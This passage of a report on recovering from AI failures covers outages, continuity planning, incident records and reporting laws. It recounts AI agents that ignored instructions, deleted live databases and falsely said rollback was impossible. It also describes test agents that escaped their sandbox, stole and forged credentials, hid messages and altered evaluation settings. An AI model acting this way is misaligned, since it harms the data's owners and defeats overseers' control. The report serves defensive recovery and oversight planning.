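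A firm can apply the same distinction to its own work. If programmers use AI to write a payroll system, an outage delays the next update, but people still get paid. If the payroll system itself calls a model to approve each payment, an outage stops the payments.

### When someone decides to end access

An outage eventually ends, but a customer whose access is deliberately cut off may never get it back. The Italian ban was a government order with almost no notice, and users' quickest response was to evade it. Firms can hardly do the same, because they have to obey the law, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit bypass tools on their devices anyway.

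A supplier can withdraw access to an AI model with little notice. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf is a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf turned to other companies that host the same models but could not get enough capacity at first, so users on its free plan lost Claude unless they connected their own Anthropic account.

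Providers also retire models. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained that the new model behaved differently and disrupted their workflows, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept access throughout. When OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice.

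Nobody measured lost output in these two cases as carefully as in Italy. The cases do suggest that a firm can count on days of notice in a dispute with a supplier and perhaps none before a government order. A firm that needs three weeks to compare a new model with the old one, claim by claim, has to start before it receives any notice.

### What a continuity plan has to keep

The outage and ban studies measure what happened to large groups of people, most of whom probably hadn't prepared. They can't show how well an organisation would cope if its staff had practised and had a written procedure. They also mostly count output, so they may miss an increase in mistakes at an office that still works at full speed without the tool.

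The usual recommendation is to practise working without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish results suggest that a lot of practice might be needed. After the software arrived, endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection fell. If AI caused the fall, working unaided about half the time was not enough to prevent it, and staff may also need feedback on what they missed.

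A hospital's audit would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each in the three months before they started using AI, so an audit can detect such a decline across a large group but not in one person.

Skilled staff will still be slower than the system they replace, so the manual procedure has to cover less. Let *a* be the number of cases that arrive each day, *m* the number staff can handle by hand, and *c* the number the firm can handle once the AI is back. After an outage of *D* days, clearing the backlog takes

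$$\frac{D\,(a-m)}{c-a} \text{ days}$$

Suppose an insurer receives 600 claims a day, its clerks can decide 200 by hand, and the restored system can handle 700. A three-day outage leaves 1,200 claims waiting, which take another 12 days to clear because the system can handle only 100 more claims a day than arrive. The insurer should therefore decide in advance which claims come first, such as those from people who can't pay for urgent treatment, and which checks the clerks may skip for small sums.

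The plan also needs a rule for when to stop using the AI's output, because a corrupted system keeps answering and staff may keep trusting it. The insurer could have clerks decide 50 randomly chosen claims a day without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the two. Suppose the AI normally gets 1% of claims wrong, and the rule is to stop using it if it gets three or more of the 50 wrong. A healthy system would trigger the rule about once in 70 working days. If the error rate rose to 10%, the rule would have an 89% chance of catching it on the first day. The daily check also gives the clerks practice and shows how their decisions compare with the AI's.

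The daily sample could miss a backdoor, so the rule should also let staff stop the system on credible evidence of tampering, even if that day's sample is clean. The rule should also name someone with the authority to stop the system at any hour.

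## Case reports of recovery after an attack or a destructive agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Both companies believe the agents were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face had to shut the agents out, repair its systems and find out whether they had altered anything its users download, because a tampered model could have spread to every organisation that installed it.

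### From intrusion to disclosure

Hugging Face published a short notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), three days after it stopped the intrusion. It published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI later published a technical report, which gives most of the dates for events on OpenAI's side.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–9 July | Agents get out of OpenAI's test environment and onto the internet |
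| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

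OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and that its own investigation had also found one of OpenAI's server names.

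Published figures for the length of the intrusion differ because they are counted from different events. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its wording on this point. The agents' recovered activity covers about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.

Most of those two and a half days fell on a weekend. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security tools produced warnings, but nothing raised their priority or linked them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

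### Rebuilding machines and replacing credentials

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also wiped one core cluster, a group of machines that engineers manage as a unit. As a precaution, it began replacing other credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

These repairs depend on one another, because an old flaw or a stolen password would let an intruder retake a rebuilt machine. There were many credentials to replace. Dubach reports that a single stored object the agents read contained 136 keys, and OpenAI reports that the credentials they collected included some for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. The agents had also obtained signing material, which lets an attacker create new credentials that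 a system accepts as genuine. Replacing individual passwords doesn't prevent this, so the owner has to replace the signing key and make every system reject credentials signed with the old one.

The team also rebuilt machines it had not shown to be compromised. The agents had left pieces of their cybersecurity test, a set of exercises in attacking software, on Hugging Face's systems. This code looked much like a *rootkit*, malware that takes deep control of a machine and hides there. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, the team struggled to tell the two apart and rebuilt a system whenever it had any doubt.

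A calculation shows why this was sensible. If ten of 100 machines with suspicious code have a real rootkit, and analysts recognise a rootkit nine times out of ten, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the analysts would probably miss at least one. Rebuilding all 100 from a clean image (a saved copy of a machine's software) removes the rootkits without anyone identifying them. This works best for machines that run programs but keep no important data. A database can't go back to a clean image without losing the records added since the image was made.

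The agents' logs were another reason not to rely on inspection. They contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, and advanced attacks were often followed by pointless commands. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, says the attacker had partly invented this evidence. He recommends rebuilding from known-good images rather than reconstructing an attack path that may include steps that never happened.

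Lee also co-wrote the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. According to the paper, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, whereas the company's own notice mentions only "the compromised nodes", meaning individual machines. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers.

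The two accounts are compatible if the larger figure includes machines where compromise was suspected but not proven. Suppose a company has 300 machines, with proof of compromise on 40 and unexplained suspicious code on another 60. It would rebuild a third of its machines while having confirmed a compromise on only 13%. Wiping a whole core cluster would raise the total further. The figure draws on inside knowledge, because the Alliance worked from the response team's own account and Lee says the team reviewed the paper. But nobody has said whether "a third" refers to machines, clusters or computing capacity, so it is a poor basis for estimating the cost of a similar repair elsewhere.

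### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

Rebuilding a machine gives it clean software but doesn't show whether the agents had altered the files Hugging Face distributes. The company and those who summarised its timeline describe the following checks.

| What the team checked | Method | Result, as worded |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users publish) | Not given in the disclosure | "no evidence of tampering" |
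| Published packages and container images (software bundled to run on any machine) | Comparison with the expected hashes | "verified clean" |
| Code repositories | Review of changes to code and to automated workflows | "no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes" (noze's summary) |
| The dataset service's internal database | Activity from the affected machines, and network records | No writes and no bulk extraction found |

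"Verified clean" is the stronger finding. The matching hashes rule out tampering by the agents, provided the list of expected hashes dates from before 11 July and the agents couldn't change it.

"No evidence of tampering" means that the team looked and found nothing, which is worth only as much as the search. Let *p* be the probability of tampering before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would have found it. If the search finds nothing, the probability of tampering becomes

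$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose *p* is 10%. If a search that catches 90% of tampering finds nothing, *p* falls to about 1%, but if the search catches only 25%, *p* falls only to 7.7%. The lower detection rate is plausible. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had scrambled their messages. The team found the rest after working out how to decode them.

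The company's wording became firmer over time. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its timeline, in which it wrote that, apart from five datasets whose contents the agents had accessed, "No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected". By then, the team had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs retrieved from a machine the agents had used as a base. These actions are good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, and none suggests that they wanted to alter other people's models. But the reconstruction covers only the actions the team could recover, and the summary doesn't mention a file-by-file comparison of the public models.

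OpenAI reports that agents modified a private Hugging Face repository, proposed the change for inclusion in the main code and triggered the repository's automated tests. The proposal was closed and the modified branch deleted without being merged or released. An unauthorised branch therefore existed for a time, so the finding in noze's summary must mean that no such branch remained. Dubach says more carefully that no unauthorised change shipped, and recommends describing in separate sentences what the agents accessed, what they modified and what was published.

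OpenAI's report describes agents publishing their own datasets on Hugging Face and reusing a public one to store private data they had taken, so "no evidence of tampering" presumably refers to everyone else's datasets.

Users who downloaded a model in mid-July can verify it without relying on the company's wording, either by comparing its hash with that of a copy from before 11 July or by checking the publisher's signature, if there is one. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories, and no repair can undo that disclosure.

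The timeline has only partial outside confirmation. noze pointed out that it was the victim's own account and that no third party had published a forensic analysis. OpenAI's report has since confirmed parts of it, including the dates and the unmerged code change. This confirmation is more useful because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the damage its agents did, but its logs can't show the condition of every file on Hugging Face.

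### How agents got back into OpenAI's systems

OpenAI also had to recover, and its first repair failed within days. The agents had been using an internal service for software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged this activity. The staff on call traced it to the cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

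OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found, and then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way out through the same service, and they went on to attack Hugging Face. The repair had addressed particular flaws, but agents were still searching for a way out and could still reach the same kind of service.

On 19 July, agents built on a different model regained administrator access with an old signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging credentials. Earlier agents had left all of these in storage that anyone on the network could read. The new agents could make themselves an administrator credential whenever they needed one, so they didn't have to keep a hidden program running. A clean-up that overlooks one file can leave an intruder with everything needed to return, and Hugging Face reduced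 this risk by rebuilding machines it had doubts about.

OpenAI's second repair went much further. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, along with its database and storage, and eventually removed the package service from that research environment.

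It also had to withdraw the model that had done most of the damage. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found another little-used checkpoint from the family still running. An organisation withdrawing a dangerous model needs a complete list of its copies, just as one restoring a model needs to know which copies are clean.

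OpenAI has reported that agents also changed evaluation settings on its research computers on 19 July. The tools that check a model or a repair therefore need accounts and machines that the system under test can't alter. Otherwise, a model might pass only because a person or an AI system had made the test easier.

### When hosted models refused to help

During the response, Hugging Face expected to use leading AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the agents had done. The team first sent the work to commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to noze, the models included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

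The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face estimates that this let the team do in hours what would usually take days, but doesn't say how much time it had lost to the refusals. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

This kind of refusal is easy to overlook when planning for outages, because the service is up and the account is valid, so a status page shows nothing wrong. Switching to a second hosted provider may not help either. Providers have similar rules about attack code, so their safeguards can be a common-cause failure for this task. A drill with harmless test requests would not have revealed the problem.

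Willison (2026), a software developer, called the episode the strongest case yet that uneven access to models makes it harder to secure software. One criticism of this view is that Hugging Face could have prepared better. Some providers already had programmes, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, that give approved security professionals access with fewer restrictions. An emergency is a bad time to apply for such access, and Hugging Face's notice doesn't mention having arranged it before the intrusion.

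Lee replies, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He has a point, since approval to use a model doesn't guarantee that it will accept a particular log, and a provider can change its filters after granting approval. Approved access also means sending the attacker's data, and perhaps live passwords, to another company. But the criticism is partly fair, because the leading hosted models may well be better at the work, and an organisation can apply for access and also keep an open-weight model ready.

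Hugging Face drew a similar lesson and now advises others to vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) adds that organisations should check that the model can analyse malicious code during a live response, and should practise handling a model's refusal in the middle of an investigation. This will be harder for a small firm. Running AI models is Hugging Face's business, so it already had suitable hardware and people who knew how to use it. A firm without them would need to reserve both in advance, and to keep the fallback where an intruder in its main systems can't reach it.

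### Coding agents that deleted live data

An agent can make recovery necessary without attacking anyone. In two well-known cases, a coding agent with legitimate access deleted a company's live data, and the owner at first believed much or all of it was gone.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring the database, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

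The second case, in April 2026, is known mainly from the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Crane reported that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The volume held both the live database and the backups Railway kept for PocketOS, so a single command deleted both. Crane's newest copy elsewhere was about three months old.

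| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent deleted | The live database | The live database and the backups stored with it |
| Could the agent's command destroy the backups? | It didn't, although the agent said it had | Yes for the customer's backups, no for the hosting company's own |
| Agent's statement about recovery | Rollback was impossible | Deleting a database volume was irreversible |
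| Was it true? | No | Not in this case |
| How the data came back | The platform's rollback feature | The hosting company restored it |

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company had restored the data and that it keeps disaster backups separate from those its customers control. PocketOS's recovery therefore depended on copies that its agent had no way to delete. The experiments on protected backups described earlier in the report had the same result under controlled conditions. But Crane hadn't known he could count on Railway's copies. In the meantime, he was relying on the old backup and piecing together recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while customers were arriving at rental firms for cars that the firms' systems no longer listed.

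Daily backups to the same volume would not have helped PocketOS. Even a weekly copy kept with another company, under a password the agent didn't have, would have limited the loss to a week of data.

Both agents underestimated the chances of recovery, probably because a language model can write a confident answer about backups without checking whether any exist. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that its agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. PocketOS's agent described what deletion normally does and had no access to information about Railway's separate copies.

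If an agent wrongly reports that data are unrecoverable, the owner may rebuild the database by hand, or let the agent keep working and overwrite data that could still have been recovered. It is safer to stop the agent first, then look for backups in the hosting company's own controls and ask its staff what they hold. An agent could just as easily report falsely that everything had been restored. Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had earlier invented data and misreported test results, so a plausible-looking table of executives would have been weak evidence that the rollback had restored the real one. A better check is to compare the number of restored records with a count taken before the deletion and kept where the agent can't edit it. Comparing a sample of entries with their original sources is better still.

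Each company then made the same accident harder to repeat. Replit began separating the development database from the live one. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website so that customers could recover their data, and it added the same delay to the older interface that the agent had used. Neither change depends on the agent following instructions, which is important because Lemkin's agent had ignored a direct instruction.

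### What a single case can establish

A single case can disprove a general assumption. The Replit case showed that an agent may not know whether its own mistake can be undone, and the Hugging Face intrusion showed that a hosted model may not help with an urgent task even when its service is running. Cases also reveal steps that a plan might leave out, such as withdrawing every copy of a dangerous model or deciding what to do with machines that nobody can confidently call clean.

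Case reports can't show how often recovery works. After one successful recovery, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%. Adding up published cases doesn't solve this, because owners who got their data back have more reason to publish than those who didn't, and some firms that lose everything may close without publishing anything. Dubach similarly argues that a single unusual test with reduced safeguards doesn't show how often agents will attack other companies.

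A single case also rarely shows which repair made the difference. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials at nearly the same time, so its success doesn't show whether it needed to rebuild a third of its infrastructure or only a tenth. OpenAI's two attempts are more informative because the first one failed, which shows that fixing known flaws was not enough there. The second repair changed too many things at once to show which of them was essential.

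Accounts of a case may also change after the first reports. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. On 30 July, it corrected its description of the outside system the agents had used as a base. It also changed its statement that the datasets held the test's answers, saying instead that they appeared to be connected to the test. The company's timeline lists five datasets, while the Cloud Security Alliance's paper lists three partial ones. Anyone using the case as evidence should note the date of the version they read, and whether its writers had a duty to report what happened or chose what to tell.

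## Incident records and what they leave out

Hugging Face chose to publish a detailed account of its recovery. For most incidents, outsiders have only a status page, a few news articles or a database entry, while the fullest records stay inside the company.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can read it | What it usually shows about recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal logs | The owner's software and staff | The owner and anyone it admits | Each action, if the logs survive |
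| Status page | The provider | Anyone | Start and end times, sometimes a cause |
| Company report after an incident | The affected company | Anyone | Causes and repairs, sometimes checks |
| Press-based database | Editors or software, from news reports | Anyone | Little beyond the fact of recovery |
| Confidential sharing scheme | Members | Members | Warnings and lessons |
| Legally required report | The developer or provider | A regulator, perhaps with a public summary | Whatever the form requires |

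*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, system details and information about tools as key evidence of why an agent failed, and finds that public databases contain none of it. These records would also help most in judging a repair. Developers can collect them for their own systems, but nobody else can check their conclusions unless they share the records.

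Sharing schemes give a limited group access to some of what incident records leave out. For example, US state and local governments exchange warnings about cyberattacks through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. California now pays for its public bodies to join, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. AI companies also share lessons less formally. In August 2026, John Lindsay of OpenAI told California legislators that the company had begun sharing what it learned from the Hugging Face intrusion with government AI institutes, including those of the US and the UK (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

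### How an incident reaches a public database

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds AI incidents by scanning the news. The AI Incident Database, an independent project, also accepts reports from the public. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also includes near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

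*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes what an AI Incident Database record contains: the organisations involved, what the system does, who was affected, the type of harm, and links to reports of the event. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Some entries appear long after the event, so this is not the number of incidents that happened in those months.

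Most incidents probably never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If 70% of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, only about 12% (0.7⁶) would appear in the database.

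An incident is much more likely to be recorded if it causes sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer with time and money to complain. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender eventually replaces it. The replacement may end the harm, but no record shows what went wrong or whether the new model has the same fault.

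Company filings don't fill this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It covers only companies registered with the commission. This excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. When the study matches an incident to a filing, the company has disclosed that type of risk but may not have described the incident.

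Nobody can use these databases to estimate how often recovery succeeds. A company that restores a clean backup before customers notice gives journalists nothing to report, so the databases under-represent quick recoveries. Companies' own accounts probably over-represent successes.

### The OECD's entry for 3 September 2026

The outages of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September did make the news, and the monitor lists them under the title *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*.

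| Field | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Summary | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed for thousands of users before "gradual recovery" |
| Reason for listing | Disruption of a critical AI service |
| AI principle | Robustness and digital security |
| Industry | Consumer services |
| People affected | Consumers |
| Harm | Economic or property |
| Business function | Citizen or customer service |
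| Task | Interaction support, chatbots |

AI software wrote the summary and the reason for listing, and the two conflict. The summary lists Gemini among the services whose failures the companies confirmed, while the reason names only the other three. The reason also describes the malfunction as ongoing, although the summary mentions recovery. The reason treats disruption of an AI service as a harm in itself, but the OECD definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote has no such category. The closest categories are disruption of critical infrastructure and harm to property.

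The entry contains only the phrase "gradual recovery" about how the services came back, with no restoration time for any function. A single end time for each company would still be too coarse, because some people who controlled Codex remotely might still have had to re-pair their devices when ChatGPT could already answer questions again.

The entry also doesn't identify the state that engineers restored. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which its engineers could have fixed by going back to the previous settings or by writing new ones. Unlike the previous settings, new ones would have no record of working and might contain another mistake. It doesn't mention any checks made before the services reopened, such as whether accounts still had the right permissions or the models gave their usual answers.

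These gaps are understandable because the OECD designed its monitor to classify incidents and reveal trends, but they matter when someone uses an entry as evidence of a good recovery. For example, two insurers might each discover at 10:00 that their claims assistant has been poisoned. One restores a backup by 14:00, but that backup is also poisoned. The other takes until 20:00 to find and test a clean copy. If the record gave only start and end times, the first insurer's recovery would look better.

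### What the law requires companies to report

Regulators can demand facts that journalists can't get. The EU and at least three US states have written reporting duties that are likely to apply to developers of powerful models. The table compares the duties in the EU, California and New York. The US laws apply to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, which they define partly by the amount of computation used in training.

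| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | The same as California |
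| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Contents | In the draft template: dates of start, end and detection, product and software version, what went wrong, likely cause | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use of the model | The same four items |
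| Start | Originally 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The online text of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still gives the August 2026 date, but a July amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 may therefore apply to few or no providers until then. The European Commission published draft guidance and a template in September 2025. The law firm Hunton notes that the draft includes downtime among its examples of an incident or malfunction. Downtime qualifies only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The failure of a hospital's triage system might qualify if a patient was seriously harmed while it was down.

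Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025, they have had to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These reports come closer to documenting recovery, but listing a planned measure doesn't show that it worked.

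The triggers for incident reporting exclude many successful recoveries. If an AI system that controls a power grid fails and engineers restore it after six hours, the disruption may be serious but isn't irreversible, so it doesn't meet a trigger that requires both. Reports collected under such a rule will over-represent failed recoveries. Sidhu and colleagues also note that neither the EU Act nor the OECD definition covers near misses, which would include a poisoned model that staff caught just before returning it to service.

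The Hugging Face intrusion was the first serious test of California's threshold. The state said the event did not meet it, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's clauses on model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said this left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a major cyberattack, and that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

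OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November, the state proposed broader incident reporting and independent checks on developers, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These recommendations are not law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, likewise concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-model law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

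The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's governor signed the final version of the act in March 2026. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive incident reports, which members of the public will also be able to submit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

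A report may comply fully with these laws without covering recovery. None of the four items in the California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, concerns the repair. A developer could mention the repair in the "short and plain statement" but doesn't have to.

Short deadlines also fall before many of the relevant facts are known. Hugging Face contained its intrusion on 13 July. A report due within 72 hours would have said much the same as the company's first notice, which was written before it knew whose agents had attacked it. A report due within 15 days could have used the detailed timeline of 27 July but not the corrections of 30 July. The EU approach handles this better because the first report can be tentative and a final report gives the root cause. Article 73 also requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation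 of the causes. This could conflict with an urgent repair, so a provider should copy the damaged system before rebuilding it.

The public has seen little of this information so far. Developers and members of the public submit reports to California through a confidential portal, and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state must publish an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 the state's register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no summaries as filed. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to show how a company recovered would probably also reveal which company it was.

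### What software can extract from written reports

Researchers who want to compare recoveries could instead collect the incident reports that cloud companies publish and have a language model turn the prose into data. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,087 reports from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 460 by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Six language models then tried to extract the same facts, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The accuracy figures below count only exact matches and are for the best model in each case.

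| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports collected | 774 | 127 | 2,186 |
| Reports labelled by hand | 150 | 95 | 215 |
| Average length | 151 words | 575 words | 533 words |
| Average accuracy across fields | 94.8% | 80.6% | 77.1% |
| Start time correct | 96.0% | 100% | 64.7% |
| End time correct | 88.7% | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Detailed root cause published | No | Yes | No |

To calculate the length of an outage, the software has to identify both the start and end times correctly. The model that was best at finding start times in Google's reports got 64.7% of them right, along with 85.1% of the end times. If the errors were independent, it would get both right for about 55% of reports. A ranking of recovery times built this way would be unreliable.

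Some errors were probably differences in wording. AWS may refer to the same place as "Ireland" or "EU-WEST-1", and an exact-match test counts only one as correct. On AWS reports, one older model identified the location correctly 48% of the time without examples and 97% with them. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

A better model can't extract information that a company left out of its incident records. AWS and Google don't publish detailed root causes, which limited the study's analysis. The study's ten fields cover the service, place, times, symptoms and causes, but not how engineers repaired the fault, which version they restored or what they checked.

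Companies could avoid the extraction problem by filling in standard fields themselves, but the fields need clear definitions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template leaves "end date" undefined, so it could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm ended. For the insurer with a 3-day outage and a backlog that takes another 12 days to clear, the incident would last 3 days under the first definition and 15 under the second. They also suggest that reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which would be useful for the date a corruption began.

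### How much to disclose

The strongest argument for disclosure is that other organisations may have the same fault without knowing it. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. Without OpenAI's disclosure, those cases might have gone unnoticed. Publication also lets others check a company's claims, as OpenAI's report allowed for parts of Hugging Face's timeline.

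The main objection to detailed reports is that they can help the next attacker. Describing an unrepaired flaw is obviously dangerous, but describing the checks can be too. If a company publishes the exact prompts it uses to search for backdoors, an attacker can choose a trigger that those prompts won't detect. Companies can reduce this risk by withholding some details until the repair is complete, and by publishing the number and type of tests while showing the prompts only to an auditor. This objection doesn't justify hiding restoration times or the date of the restored copy.

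Legal exposure is harder to avoid. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an injured customer may still find useful evidence in the report. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the RAISE Act does not let private individuals sue under it and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. This does not protect a company from claims under other laws. Staff who expect a lawsuit may write less, or let a lawyer remove an admission that nobody tested the backup. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, lists hesitancy within organisations and a lack of incentives among the reasons that incidents go unreported.

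Aviation has the best-known compromise. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses to NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The scheme doesn't protect people who commit crimes. A separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss reporting system for AI.

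Copying the aviation scheme would solve only part of the problem. Other companies could learn from an anonymous account of a poisoned backup to test their own, but a hospital couldn't use it to judge whether its supplier had recovered. For that, the supplier has to disclose the facts under its own name or let an outsider examine them. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the Hugging Face incident, and that the reviewers would publish their own findings. Reviewers can read sensitive logs that the public can't. Their conclusions are more credible if they choose what to examine and the company can't edit what they publish.

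### What an outsider needs to judge a recovery

A company can leave out attack code, customer data and the exact test prompts but still provide enough information for someone else to assess whether it recovered safely.

| What to record | What an outsider can judge from it |
|---|---|
| When the corruption began, how staff know, and when they noticed | Whether the restored copy is likely to predate it |
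| When each function returned, and whether fully or in reduced form | How long users went without each function |
| The restored version, its date and its hash | Whether it is the intended version |
| What staff rebuilt, replaced or left in place, including credentials | Whether an attacker could return the same way |
| Each check before reopening, with its coverage, its result and who ran it | How much weight a clean result deserves |
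| Lost work, and effects that nobody can undo | What harm remains after the repair |
| What nobody checked | Which risks are still open |
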